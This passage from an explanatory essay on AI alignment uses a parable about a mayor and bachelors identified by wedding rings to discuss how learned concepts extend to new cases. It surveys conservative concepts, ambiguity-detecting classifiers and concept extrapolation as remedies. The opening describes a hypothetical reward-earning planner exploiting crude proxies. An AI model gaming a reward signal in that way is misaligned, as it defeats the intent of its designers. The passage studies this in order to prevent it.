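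Valiant's robots needed to agree only about natural inputs. That is a reasonable standard for robots that wait for elephants to appear, but not for a robot that is free to build things and earns a reward whenever another robot exclaims "elephant". The planner will exploit a rival concept, a false belief or a crude sign in the same way, so the correct diagnosis affects the remedy but not the danger. If Alice had been counting the bachelors, the mayor could have explained the purpose of the scheme, and she would have stopped looking at rings. Nora would need a different instruction, and the gate would need a different design.

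### Extending a concept to new cases

The most direct remedy is to add correctly labeled altered cases to the training examples. This helps with the kinds of alteration that someone has thought of, but the narrow improvement of the Qwen models shows that it may not help much with other kinds.

In 2016 Jessica Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI alignment, discussed learning "conservative" concepts, which exclude unusual cases. A system looking for a bachelor would then choose someone very like the bachelors it had seen. This suits the matchmaker, who would miss only a few eligible guests. It would be disastrous for the mayor, because the conservative version of "bachelor" in the town is the ring rule. She needs a conservative version of "not a bachelor", which would count a man as no longer a bachelor only if he resembled the married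 men in every relevant way. A designer therefore has to know which errors a search would exploit before deciding whether to make the concept or its opposite conservative.

Taylor and colleagues also considered systems that detect when their training examples leave a case undecided and ask about it. Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn developed a similar method in 2022. They train several classifiers that fit the labelled examples but disagree as much as possible about a set of unlabelled ones. A few additional labels then show which classifier to keep. In the town, one classifier might rely on rings and another on the marriage register, and Tom with his ring on would be a good case to ask about. But the unlabelled examples have to include someone like Tom. If they all come from the town, the classifiers can disagree only about the married men without rings, and the labelled examples already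 settle those cases, so someone would have to imagine the man with the inherited ring and add him.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, argues that a system should do more than notice the ambiguity. Under his proposal, concept extrapolation, it should work out the different ways a concept could extend to a new situation, then either choose among them as its designers would want or act acceptably under all of them. In Tom's case, the system would only need to ask the teacher one question. For the Pope, or for a man in a society without marriage, the teacher may have no settled answer, in which case the system would be helping to decide what "bachelor" will mean.
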